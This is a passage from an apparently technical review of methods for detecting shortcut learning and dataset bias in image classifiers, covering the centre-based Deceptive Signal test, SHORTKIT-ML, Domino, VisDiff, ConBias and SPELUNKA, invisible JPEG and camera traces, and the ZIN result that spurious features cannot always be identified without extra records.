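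The researchers removed all of one centre's slides from the training data, trained a model on the rest, and measured its errors on the removed slides. They then put back only that centre's slides of one cancer and trained again. If the model learns what the cancer looks like, the extra slides shouldn't make it worse at recognising the other cancer. If it learns to associate the centre's staining or scanner with the cancer that was put back, it will start to give that diagnosis for every slide from the centre.

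The worked example used Asterand as the centre. When trained without any Asterand slides, the model misclassified 48 of 256 adenocarcinoma slides (19%). When its training set also included Asterand's squamous slides, it misclassified 198 (77%), and its errors on squamous slides fell from 149 of 257 to 2.

The score, called the Deceptive Signal, compares the two changes. For each class, Δ is the error rate after some of the centre's slides return minus the error rate without any. Then

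S = Δ(class still missing) − Δ(class put back),

or 0.58 − (−0.57) = 1.15 here. When several classes return, the formula uses their average. S can run from −2 to 2, and zero means no sign of a shortcut.

Kheiri and colleagues repeated this with three types of network, data from three, four or five centres, and five random starting points for each setting. All 30 average scores were positive, from 0.13 to 1.15. The highest, for a ResNet, doesn't fit the error rates printed beside it, which give about 0.37. The other 29 still support the finding that these networks readily learn to recognise a centre. (The worked example and the tables seem to name the two cancers the opposite way round, so the scores are hard to compare by type of cancer.)

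The size of S is harder to interpret. Half of the 1.15 comes from the fall in errors on the squamous slides, and some of that could be real learning about how squamous tumours look at Asterand. S would still have been 0.57 if the adenocarcinoma errors had stayed at 19%. The change in errors on adenocarcinoma, the missing class, is easier to interpret, and a rise from 19% to 77% is strong evidence of a shortcut. But class imbalance may also have contributed to that rise. The slides from the other centres were evenly split between the two cancers, so adding squamous slides gave the model more squamous examples overall, which may have made it favour that diagnosis at every centre. Testing the models on a centre absent from the training data would show how much of the effect came from this imbalance.

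The experiment also creates the association it tests. After the squamous slides return, every Asterand slide in the training data shows the same cancer, so the centre predicts the label perfectly within that group. The original collection may be far more mixed. A high S shows that a network will use the centre if it helps predict the label, but an auditor still needs the utility of the centre in the real dataset to know how much it helps there. The experiment also takes many training runs, because each centre needs one run without it and one for each class put back. Across five settings, three networks and five starting points, that comes to 225 runs.

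### Looking for attributes in embeddings

Checking the embeddings of an existing network takes less computation. An auditor can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict an attribute from the embeddings. Drenkow and colleagues did this with a network they had trained to recognise malignant lesions in ISIC 2019. The probe predicted the year of collection with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the surrogate trained specifically to predict it. This shows that the network kept the information, but not whether it used it for its diagnoses. Some of the information may have been there before the network was trained on any lesions, because it was first trained on ImageNet.

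*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines probes with other tests, including clustering, comparisons of error rates between groups, and tests of how a classifier's training responds to minority groups. The toolkit contains over 20 methods, and the researchers tested 13 that need only embeddings, labels and attributes. Each method gives a yes or no, and the toolkit counts the yes results.

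To check for false alarms, the researchers generated artificial embeddings with no difference between the groups. Three methods flagged them every time, and a frequency-based method did so when the embeddings had 512 numbers each. The false alarms disappeared when at least seven of the 12 methods used on the artificial data had to agree. The researchers also advise dropping the three faulty methods when counting flags in real data.

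That advice changes the results a lot. The researchers tested embeddings of images from CheXpert, from MIMIC-CXR, which is another chest X-ray collection, and from CelebA:

| Data | Attribute | Methods that flagged it, of 13 | After dropping three, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Sex | 6 to 8 | 3 to 5 |
| CheXpert | Race | 6 to 7 | 3 to 4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex | 5 to 6 | 2 to 3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Race | 5 | 2 |
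| CelebA | Gender, tested against three labels such as "heavy makeup" | 10 | 7 |

The CelebA result is convincing, but the result for race in MIMIC-CXR is weak. Cajas and colleagues say that five methods tend to flag medical data: the three faulty ones, the frequency-based method and a clustering method. One of the tested networks produces embeddings of 768 numbers. If those five methods are the ones that flagged race, and the frequency-based method is also unreliable for embeddings of that size, only the clustering method is left. Within each network, the methods also flagged age in exactly the same pattern as race, which suggests that the flags depend more on the methods than on the attribute.

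A missing flag doesn't prove that an attribute is absent, either. The probes found sex easily, with an F1 score of 0.99 for one network on MIMIC-CXR, but missed race. Cajas and colleagues think race is present in a form that a simple classifier can't separate. That is plausible, since Pavlak and colleagues cite earlier research in which networks identified patients' race from medical images. But the MIMIC-CXR test used only about 1,500 X-rays and merged all non-White patients into one group, so it may have been too crude to find race in any form.

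The toolkit also measures only one of the two conditions for a shortcut. It checks whether embeddings reveal an attribute when the label is held fixed (detectability), but not whether the attribute predicts the label (utility). It will therefore flag a network whose embeddings reveal a patient's sex because men's and women's chests differ, even if sex has no link with the diagnosis. The flag is still useful for a general-purpose network, because hospitals may use its embeddings for many tasks, and sex may have high utility in some of them.

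### Recorded attributes and expert judgement

All of these tests work only on recorded attributes. G-AUDIT could not score rulers in ISIC 2019 because the researchers had no labels for them, but it could have done so in HAM10000, where rulers and ink markings have public labels. The test in The Deceptive Signal needs the name of the centre, which many medical datasets omit to protect patients.

Missing values can also be shortcuts. If one clinic never recorded patients' ages, a blank age identifies the clinic. Drenkow and colleagues excluded images with missing attributes from their ISIC audit, but when they audited a table of intensive-care patients, missing values made up a large share of the most detectable attributes.

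Ranking attributes separately can also hide how a high-ranking attribute affects particular groups. In the medical notes used to study stigmatising language about patients, a model could learn more about some labels from the clinical specialty than from race or sex. But the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on specialty could therefore treat Black and White patients differently, even though race scored lower.

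Useful medical signs also score highly on utility and detectability, so high scores alone can't show whether an attribute is a shortcut. As with the birds' backgrounds, that depends on the task. A chest drain in an X-ray is good evidence of pneumothorax for a program that searches old records, since doctors insert drains to treat the condition. For a program that looks for untreated cases, it is a shortcut, because those patients don't have a drain yet. The scores would be the same for both programs, so someone who knows the medicine and the intended use has to decide.

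Removing a shortcut after finding it may not be enough. Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New England, describes models that appeared to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer. The models relied on cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. The researchers had little success eliminating these cues because the models learned other hidden patterns that nobody had thought to list as attributes.

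## Searching for biases nobody has listed

The tests of utility and detectability need recorded attributes, so researchers have built three kinds of tools to suggest new ones. Slice discovery groups the images that a trained model gets wrong and looks for what they share. Caption-and-count methods describe images in words and compare how often each word appears in different sets of images. Concept methods split a trained model's internal numbers into components and look for those that seem to cause its mistakes.

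These tools produce hypotheses, which may be wrong. So if a tool reports that the doctors in the invented photographs tend to wear lanyards, the auditor still has to label the lanyards and calculate their utility.

### Grouping a model's mistakes

A slice is a subset of images that share a feature and on which a model does unusually badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that uses chest drains in X-rays as a shortcut. If nobody recorded which patients had drains, nothing in the data identifies the patients without them as a group.

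Their tool, also called Domino, needs the trained model and a set of labelled images. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP, or a similar network trained on medical images and reports, turns every image into an embedding.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the images into groups whose members have similar embeddings, the same label and the same prediction. One group might be women doctors whom the model labelled as nurses. A setting controls how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embeddings.
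3. Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, so that a group of doctors doesn't simply get the description "doctor". It then picks the best match for the remainder from a prepared list of phrases.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they knew where the model failed. They built the cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the failing group in 36% of them, and earlier methods in no more than 23%. In some cases the model failed because of a correlation in its training data, the situation closest to a shortcut. On photographs of this kind, a much simpler method beat Domino's clustering. It only sorted the images by true and predicted label, which in the invented set would put all the doctors labelled as nurses in one pile. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like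 theirs could give people a false sense of security.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from slices. They trained a small network to recognise objects in COCO and prepared 60 slices: 20 made by Domino, 20 made by another tool called PlaneSpot, and 20 random samples of the network's mistakes. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices of 20 pictures and described the kind of picture that gave the network trouble. The researchers then looked for more pictures that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than on the same object in general.

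The students were right 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant, and about a quarter of the conclusions people drew from Domino were still wrong. The percentages leave out 44 of the 180 descriptions, for which the researchers couldn't find 15 matching pictures, so they are weak evidence about rare situations.

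Descriptions were no more reliable when the pictures in a slice looked alike. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two tools. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the tools select for errors. Suppose a network recognises 90% of giraffes behind fences, and a tool gathers the ones the network missed. Every picture in the slice will show a fence, although the network usually recognises giraffes behind fences. The three students who looked at the same slice all gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time. An auditor should therefore check every description on pictures that the tool didn't select.

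### Comparing images through words

Bias-to-Text gets its words from the images instead of a prepared list. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, collect the images of one class that a trained classifier got wrong. One program captions them and another extracts the common keywords. CLIP then gives each keyword a score:

score = (average similarity to the misclassified images) − (average similarity to the correctly classified images).

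A word such as "bird", which fits both groups, scores close to zero. For a classifier that recognises blond hair in CelebA, the method returned "man", because the classifier often missed blond men. It also found biases that nobody had planted. An ImageNet classifier labelled ants as bees when the picture contained flowers. In Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from countries with different incomes, the method returned "cave" for wardrobes in dark rooms in poorer countries.

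Kim and colleagues support the score with a correlation of −0.95 between it and the classifier's accuracy on images that fit the keyword. But they also measured the fit with CLIP, so both numbers come from the same similarities and would correlate even if CLIP misread the images. The ant images are better evidence because readers can check them without CLIP.

An auditor can use VisDiff before any classifier has been trained. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tool, which compares two sets of images, such as the doctors and the nurses. VisDiff captions 20 random images from each set with a model called BLIP-2, and GPT-4 proposes differences based on the captions. After several rounds with new samples, CLIP checks each proposal against all the images. VisDiff then ranks the proposals by how well they separate the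 two sets and drops those that fail a significance test.

One of VisDiff's hardest test pairs contrasted people practising yoga in the mountains with people meditating there. VisDiff's first proposal scored 61% on the hardest pairs, and the best of its first five scored 80%. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) reports that giving VisDiff fuller descriptions of each set raised nearly all of its scores, and newer language models would probably raise them further.

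A better language model wouldn't fix the sampling. If a feature appears in 2% of the doctors' pictures, a sample of 20 will miss it about two times out of three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). When the feature appears, it will usually be in only one caption, so the language model is unlikely to mention it. VisDiff is therefore better at finding common differences than rare ones.

ConBias also works on a dataset alone, but it relies on existing annotations of the objects in each image. The method, from *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2024), counts how often each object or combination of objects appears with each class and flags the largest differences between classes. It was tested on Waterbirds, a popular benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which 95% of the training birds are on the matching background. ConBias flagged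 beaches and oceans for waterbirds, and trees and forests for landbirds. An image generator then produced images of the missing combinations, such as a landbird at the beach.

ConBias compares numbers of images, not shares of each class. If a third of the doctors and a third of the nurses in the invented set wore glasses, that would be 200 doctors and 133 nurses, and ConBias would report a gap of 67 images even though glasses were equally common in both jobs. It also considers only combinations that appear with every class, so it would miss a photographer's signature that appeared only on images of waterbirds, which would be a perfect shortcut.

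### How SPELUNKA works

People use vision-language models to search collections of images, and a search for "good person" has no correct answer. There are no misclassified images to collect, so Domino and Bias-to-Text don't apply. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Spelunka*, adapt caption counting to this situation:

1. A captioning model describes every image in a collection, up to 2,000 for each subject.
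2. A language model lists the objects and descriptions in each caption, using at most two words for each. A clustering program merges synonyms such as "TV" and "television", and anything that appears fewer than ten times drops out. The remaining items are called entities.
3. The audited model ranks the images by how well they match a search phrase.
4. SPELUNKA compares each entity's share of the top-ranked images with its share of the whole collection: Δ = p_top − p_all.
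5. It repeats the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the images, a procedure known as a bootstrap. It reports the entity if the middle 95% of the results excludes zero and, in most of the analyses, if the shift is at least five percentage points.

Parent and colleagues searched FairFace, a collection of face photographs, for "person" with several models. In AIMv2's results, the share of Asian women among the top-ranked images was 18.7 percentage points higher than in the whole collection. The share was 16.9 points higher for Asian men and 12.3 points higher for smiling people. In another test, the researchers turned half of a set of television photographs grey and searched the set for "expensive" with a CLIP model. None of the top 20 images was grey, and SPELUNKA identified "black-and-white" as the largest shift.

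To check that such associations come from the model rather than from one dataset, Parent and colleagues repeated the "person" search on UTKFace, a second set of faces. They could compare 15 findings from FairFace, each pairing one entity with one model, and 14 had the same sign on both datasets. That is far more than expected by chance, although seven of the 15 come from AIMv2 and some overlap, such as "smiling" and "smiling woman". The sizes of the shifts were less consistent. Only eight of the 15 reached five points on UTKFace, and the shift for "shirt" in one CLIP model fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

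SPELUNKA's headline result, an average AUROC (another name for AUC) of 0.93, instead measures how well a classifier predicted which images the model would rank in its top 5% for a search. The classifier's inputs were each image's similarities, in the model's embeddings, to the 16 entities with the largest shifts for that search. The average covers six searches in four collections. Domino's clustering, adapted to the same task, averaged 0.79. With only two entities, SPELUNKA averaged 0.78, and for jewellery it scored 0.56.

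The 0.93 means that the 16 entities together capture most of what the ranking depends on, but they need not be biases. A search for jewellery ought to favour rings and bracelets, and those words would help the classifier as much as a spurious cue would. The similarities also seem to come from the same embeddings as the ranking, which makes prediction easier. None of the four comparison methods used 16 randomly chosen words, so it isn't clear what score random words would have reached.

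### When the captioner is biased

A captioning model makes mistakes of its own, and it may mention a tie more reliably than a facial expression. Parent and colleagues argue that SPELUNKA gets the direction of a bias right anyway. Let α be the share of images containing an entity whose captions mention it, and β the share of images without the entity whose captions mention it by mistake. As with the labelling errors described earlier, the observed share is β + (α − β)p, where p is the true share. When SPELUNKA subtracts one share from the other, the β at the front cancels:

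Δ_observed = (α − β) × Δ_true.

If the captioner is better than chance, α is larger than β, and the observed shift has the same sign as the true one. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.02, a real increase of 20 points would appear as an increase of 9.6 points.

Parent and colleagues also prove a version for limited numbers of images, but its guarantee is weak. If the top-ranked set is 100 images out of 2,000, it covers only shifts above about 15 points at 95% confidence. Only two of the 15 face findings are that large, so the other 13 depend on the bootstrap.

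The argument has a more serious problem, because it assumes that α and β are the same in the top-ranked images as in the whole collection. The top-ranked images are not a random sample. A model asked for "nurse" will probably favour clear, typical pictures, and those are also the easiest to caption. Suppose that 30% of the pictures in a hospital collection show a stethoscope, and so do 30% of the top-ranked ones. The captioner mentions the stethoscope in 50% of the pictures that have one, but in 80% of the top-ranked ones, because more of them are close-ups. With β at 2% throughout, the observed shares are

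- whole collection: 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.30 = 16.4%
- top-ranked images: 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.30 = 25.4%

SPELUNKA would report a shift of nine points where there is none. It could even report a real drop of five points as a rise of five, because if only 25% of the top-ranked pictures had a stethoscope, the observed share would still be 21.5%. The bootstrap wouldn't reveal the error, because it measures how much the result varies between samples, and the captioner would make the same mistakes in every sample.

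These figures are invented, and the real difference in error rates may be much smaller. Parent and colleagues found that three captioning models gave similar results, and that the frequencies of jewellery types and happy faces came close to the true labels. These findings suggest that errors are small across a whole collection, but they don't compare the top-ranked images with the rest. The repeat on UTKFace doesn't rule out a difference either, since a captioner that describes typical faces more fully would do so in both sets. An auditor can test the assumption with little work by labelling a flagged entity by hand in 100 top-ranked images and 100 others, then calculating α and β separately for each group. Rare entities would require more images.

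SPELUNKA audits a model, but its captioning steps don't depend on that model. A builder could use them on a training set and compare the captions for images of doctors with those for images of nurses. The same caution would apply, because a captioner might mention a stethoscope more often when the person wearing it is a man.

### Looking inside a trained model

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) search a classifier's internal numbers for shortcuts. They cut images into patches, record how the network responds to each patch, and break the responses down into about ten recurring patterns, or concepts. One concept might respond to feathers and another to waves.

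For each image the classifier got wrong, Vitry and colleagues then use the gradient to calculate how the classifier's internal numbers for that image would have to change to make the right answer more likely. A waterbird the classifier missed presumably looks like a waterbird, so the correction probably adds water. A landbird it took for a waterbird probably has water behind it, and the correction removes the water. Each concept's score is the average of two rates: how often the correction switches it on for missed images, and how often it switches it off for wrongly included ones. They treat scores above 0.55 as signs of a shortcut.

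On Waterbirds, the concepts above that threshold were mostly backgrounds. Suppressing them raised the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA, where models are known to use gender as a shortcut for identifying blond hair, the same step raised the lowest group's accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. However, the flagged concepts matched gender only weakly and seemed to represent the shape and length of the hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that cues to gender are spread over the whole face, so a method based on patches can't capture them as one concept.

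The method may also mistake a legitimate feature for a shortcut. If the classifier missed a bird because its beak was hidden, the correction might add a beak, which would raise the beak's score as a shortcut. The threshold may be too low. In a test with coloured digits, no concept in the unbiased models scored above 0.7, so concepts scoring between 0.55 and 0.7 could still be false alarms. When the classifier makes few mistakes, the method has few corrections to examine.

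*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) shows where in the images an audited classifier seems to use an attribute that somebody has already named, such as sex. The method adds two models, one trained on data balanced for that attribute and one trained to predict it. For all three models, heat maps mark the regions that influenced each prediction. The method looks for agreement between the audited classifier and the attribute model that the balanced model can't explain, then groups the images by recurring pattern.

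In a classifier that detected fluid around the lungs in CheXpert chest X-rays, the patterns linked to sex were around the breast shadow and below the lungs. The method can't discover unlisted attributes, so Achara and colleagues suggest running slice discovery first and then examining each candidate. They also found that suppressing the flagged regions didn't reliably help when the cue was spread across the image, as with differences in staining or scanners between hospitals.

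Heat maps are a common way to explain a model's predictions, but they may not help someone who doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs to train models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then tested heat maps, measures of a model's sensitivity to a named concept, and rankings of the most influential training images.

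When the researchers knew about a visible cue, such as a tag, and tested for it, heat maps and the concept method usually revealed it. When they examined only images without the cue, as an unsuspecting auditor would, none of the methods reliably showed that the model was faulty. Blur was hard to detect even when they knew to look for it. Heat maps also highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it.

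Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed model. Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty model was 4. Among people who saw explanations but got no warning about possible spurious cues, it was 3, which is doubtful but not a rejection. It fell to 2 only among people who had both a warning and the concept method. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown correlations. The main experiments of Parent, Vitry, Achara and their colleagues test models, not people, so they don't show whether an auditor would interpret the newer tools correctly.

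The tools differ in what an auditor must have before starting:

| Tool | Works without a trained model to audit | Also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | No | Class labels and enough mistakes |
| Bias-to-Text | No | Class labels and enough mistakes |
| VisDiff | Yes | Two sets of images to compare |
| ConBias | Yes | Class labels and reliable object annotations |
| SPELUNKA | No | A search phrase |
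| Gradient probes (Vitry and colleagues) | No | Class labels, enough mistakes and access to the network's internal numbers |
| Shortcut groups (Achara and colleagues) | No | A named attribute and two more models |

### Missing words and planted biases

A caption-and-count tool can report only what its captions mention. A caption is unlikely to include the year of collection or the original size of the image, which were the top attributes in the ISIC 2019 audit, and even less likely to include traces that people can't see. SPELUNKA's limit of two words also loses the relationships between the things it lists. A list with "man" and "organ" would be the same whether the man was playing the organ or standing near it.

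Methods based on embeddings avoid captions but have a similar limit. If CLIP places pictures with and without a certain cue in the same region, Domino's clustering has little basis for separating them. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that embeddings learned from web data may reflect society's biases, and ask whether such embeddings make errors on some groups less likely to be found. Using several captioning models may help with random errors, but models that learned from similar web pages probably miss many of the same things.

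The usual benchmarks hardly test for these limits. Chakraborty, Kim, Vitry, Achara, Parent and their colleagues all used Waterbirds, which has one strong planted bias that is easy to see and describe. ConBias's extra images raised accuracy on a balanced test from 67.1% to 77.9% for Waterbirds, but only from 58.5% to 58.8% for a set of ordinary COCO photographs. On Waterbirds, SPELUNKA extracted frequent words such as "ocean" and "trees" from the test images, which shows that the captions mention backgrounds, but not that the tool detected their link with the type of bird.

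Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, planted several faults at once in models trained on artificial images. How well the discovery tools worked depended on the number of faults and the features that defined them, so a tool's score on a model with one planted bias may not carry over to a model with five. Planted tests can also be too harsh, because a model trained on real photographs may have faults that nobody planted, and a tool gets no credit for reporting them. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also used simulated models whose errors, apart from the planted ones, were random.

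Findings such as the ants on flowers are a better test because nobody planted them and new photographs can confirm them. But confirmation shows only that a reported bias is real, not how many others the tool missed. Counting those would require a complete list of the biases in the training set, which is what the tool is meant to produce.

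## What inspection of a dataset cannot show

Better tools would find more of the biases that nobody has listed, but they would still miss some. Images contain signals that people can't see, and whether a correlation is spurious depends on facts outside the dataset. An auditor also can't count people who were never photographed, or inspect a collection that its owner keeps secret.

### Traces that viewers can't see

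People and captioning models describe what a picture shows, but a network learns from the pixel values, which also carry marks of the camera that took the picture and the software that saved it. If the images in some classes come mostly from certain cameras or programs, a network can learn those marks instead of the objects, and an auditor looking through the images will not notice the marks.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, tested this on ImageNet and a LAION collection. They started with JPEG, the usual format for photographs, which saves space by discarding fine detail. The software that saves the file chooses a quality level and how coarsely to store colour. The researchers treated each combination of the two as one setting and measured how closely the settings went with ImageNet's classes. Their measure was Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to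 1 (one attribute fixes the other):

V = √( χ² / (N × (k − 1)) ), with χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

The sum covers every combination of the two attributes, and the expected counts are those you would see if the attributes were unrelated. N is the number of images, and k is the number of categories in whichever attribute has fewer. In the invented set of doctors and nurses, each of the four counts differs from its expected value by 144 (for instance, there are 450 male doctors, against an expected 306). That gives a χ² of 346 and a V of √(346/1,000), or 0.59.

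V between JPEG settings and classes was 0.047 in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet and 0.067 in the full version. Small random differences add up across so many classes, so V would be about 0.03 and 0.04 respectively even if settings and classes were unrelated. Still, networks trained on the full version were more sensitive to JPEG settings than those trained on the smaller one. This is weak evidence on its own, because the networks also trained on different numbers of images and classes.

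So Stojnić and colleagues created the association themselves. They randomly assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each of the 1,000 classes and re-saved every image, using the class's setting for a chosen share of the images and a random setting for the rest. V is roughly equal to that share. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset.

A simple classifier could read the JPEG setting from the network's embeddings more easily as the association grew stronger. Accuracy on the original test images fell when the association was strong, but not noticeably when it was weak. But when the researchers re-saved the test images by the same rule as the training images, accuracy rose with the strength of the association. A builder who sets aside part of a collection for testing would see this rise and mistake it for skill. The networks also got better at telling how someone had resized an image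 and which make of camera took it, although the rule involved neither.

The effect also shows up without any tampering. The researchers used a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet to classify each test image by its nearest neighbours among labelled images. In one run, the images of the correct class shared the test image's JPEG setting, and in the other, the images of the wrong classes did. Accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the runs, and by 4.2 points when they varied resizing instead.

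Camera settings have similar links with captions. Some files contain Exif data, in which the camera records its model, exposure and lens settings. Only about 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, part of the cleaned LAION-5B, still have it. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that photographs with captions about football had longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. They then chose three subsets of 6.4 million images each and measured V between the topic and the combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity:

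| Subset | Images chosen for each combination of camera settings | V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Only those from its 40 commonest topics | 0.396 |
| Baseline | A random sample | 0.255 |
| Weaker | Equal numbers from each of its topics | 0.166 |

A CLIP-style network was trained from scratch on each subset. The network trained on the stronger subset recognised objects worst, and the type of camera interfered most with its matches. The one trained on the weaker subset recognised objects best, and the camera usually interfered less. These subsets differ in more than V, because choosing images by topic also changes how varied the pictures are, which may explain some of the gain. The first experiment, which changed only the JPEG settings, is cleaner evidence.

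Auditors can't see these signals by eye, but they can measure them if they have the original files. A JPEG setting is an attribute like any other, so they can calculate its V with the label or score it with G-AUDIT. A hospital that keeps its files as the scanner wrote them should do this. It works much less well for web images. The 40 million images are about 2% of Re-LAION-2B, and they may not resemble the rest, since many websites strip camera data from uploads. Girrbach and colleagues also note that LAION-400M's images are all resized to 256 by 256 pixels. The resized files record how the downloader saved them, though traces of earlier processing may survive in the pixels.

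Generated images are even harder to audit by inspection. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on Stable Diffusion images, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG setting. Because the setting never varied, an auditor would find no association between it and class. Yet the networks were about as sensitive to JPEG settings and resizing as networks trained on real photographs. The generator had probably reproduced traces of such processing from its own training data.

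Builders can weaken this kind of shortcut without finding it first. Randomly blurring the training images, shifting their colours and turning some of them grey cut the 2.7-point gap to 1.4. These changes lowered accuracy by about one point, but raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. They don't suit every task, because a model that detects reddened skin, for example, needs the colours.

### One set of photographs, two verdicts

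Even an auditor who could measure every correlation in a dataset would not know which ones were spurious, because that depends on where people will use the model, and the dataset does not contain that information.

Suppose two customers receive the same photographs of doctors and nurses, in which most of the doctors wear white coats and most of the nurses wear blue scrubs. One is the hospital with the door system. It issues coats to doctors and scrubs to nurses, and its mix of men and women changes whenever it hires, so clothing is the dependable cue and gender is spurious. The other is an archive that wants to sort staff photographs from dozens of hospitals in the 1950s. Nearly all the doctors in those photographs are men and nearly all the nurses are women, but each hospital had its own uniforms, so gender is the dependable cue and clothing is spurious. Relying on gender would still misfile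 the few women doctors. Every count, odds ratio and utility score is the same for both customers, so these measures cannot be used to determine which cue is spurious for which customer.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove a formal version of this in *ZIN*. They call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, so its relation to the label is the same wherever the images come from. Their example uses red or green handwritten digits, half from each of two sources. The table gives the percentage of images in which each feature matches the label.

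| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Both sources mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Case A, colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Case B, shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Case B, colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Shape is the stable feature in case A, and colour is in case B. But once someone mixes the sources without recording where each image came from, the two cases are identical. In both cases, shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of the images, shape alone in 11.25%, colour alone in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. A program that receives only images and labels must treat the two cases alike, so it will pick the wrong feature in at least one.

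Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested several methods on new images, in which the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Gets the source of each image | Accuracy, case A | Accuracy, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Ordinary training mostly relied on colour, which predicts the label better in the mixed data. EIIL uses a first, biased model to infer the sources, on the assumption that this model relied on a spurious cue. The assumption held in case A, but in case B the first model had relied on the correct cue, so EIIL learned to avoid it. IRM looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every source, and it did well in both cases when the sources were known.

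The theorem extends the example to any mixture of sources that contains a spurious feature related to the label. For each such mixture, there is another possible explanation of how the data arose that gives exactly the same distribution of images and labels, but in which at least one of the spurious features is stable.

What breaks the tie is some extra record *Z* about each image, such as its date or location. Let *X_v* be the stable features, *X_s* any spurious one, and ρ(Z) a way of sorting the images into groups by that record. With H for entropy, as in the calculation of utility, Lin and colleagues require two things:

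1. H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every grouping. Once you know the stable features, the group tells you nothing more about the label.
2. H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, with C above zero, for at least one grouping. Each spurious feature must relate to the label differently in some of the groups.

In case A, a record of the source meets both conditions. Shape leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label whether or not you know the source. Colour leaves 0.610 bits if you don't know the source and 0.595 if you do. This small difference is the only thing that marks colour as the unstable feature. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, their method finds the stable features when both conditions hold and fails when either doesn't. The proofs cover simple ways of selecting features and don't extend to deep networks in general.

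Their experiments suggest that partial records help in practice. They trained a network to recognise smiling without gender labels, using CelebA photographs chosen so that smiling was correlated with gender. Ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy on the worst test set. Their method reached 67.3% when given seven other attributes, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", but did no better than ordinary training when given only one. IRM, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

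An auditor of the doctor and nurse photographs could therefore record the hospital and year of each picture. If the link between gender and job varied between hospitals while the link between clothing and job didn't, that would be evidence against relying on gender. But if all the hospitals hire in the same way, the second condition fails and gender looks as dependable as clothing. The auditor also has to know that the hospital and year neither cause the label nor result from it, because otherwise the first condition can fail, and the auditor can't determine the direction of causation by counting images.

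Tan, Yong and colleagues (2023) offer the strongest reply in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*. They prove that, under conditions they call mild, a program doesn't need a record of the source if it sorts images by attributes that are independent of the label. This doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, because the conditions replace the missing record with an assumption about how the data arose. The assumption may often be right, as EIIL's was in case A, but the dataset can't confirm it, so an auditor who relies on it should state it.

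### People and places outside the collection

An auditor calculates every figure from the images in the dataset. If a group has no images there, the dataset looks the same as it would if the group didn't exist, so no calculation on the images alone can reveal that the group is missing.

On their third real dataset, Lin and colleagues trained models to identify land cover, such as grassland, from satellite readings of places outside Africa. With ordinary training, the models were right on 75.9% of new readings from familiar regions and 58.3% of readings from Africa. Adding climate data raised accuracy slightly to 76.6% in familiar regions but lowered it to 54.8% in Africa. A builder who tested only on familiar regions would have seen the improvement and kept the climate data.

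Comparing the data with an outside reference would have revealed this gap. The readings include their latitude and longitude, so plotting them on a world map shows that a continent is missing. This method works when the collection records the right attribute and the reference has a category for what is missing.

The reference may have the same gap as the collection, though. Suppose, using invented figures, that doctors examine 90 of every 100 melanomas on light skin but only 60 of every 100 on dark skin. A set of clinical photographs would contain only the examined lesions, and every one of them could have the correct diagnosis. A cancer registry is the obvious reference, but it lists only diagnosed cancers, so it also lacks the 40 overlooked melanomas on dark skin until someone finds them. An auditor who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the photographs were representative.

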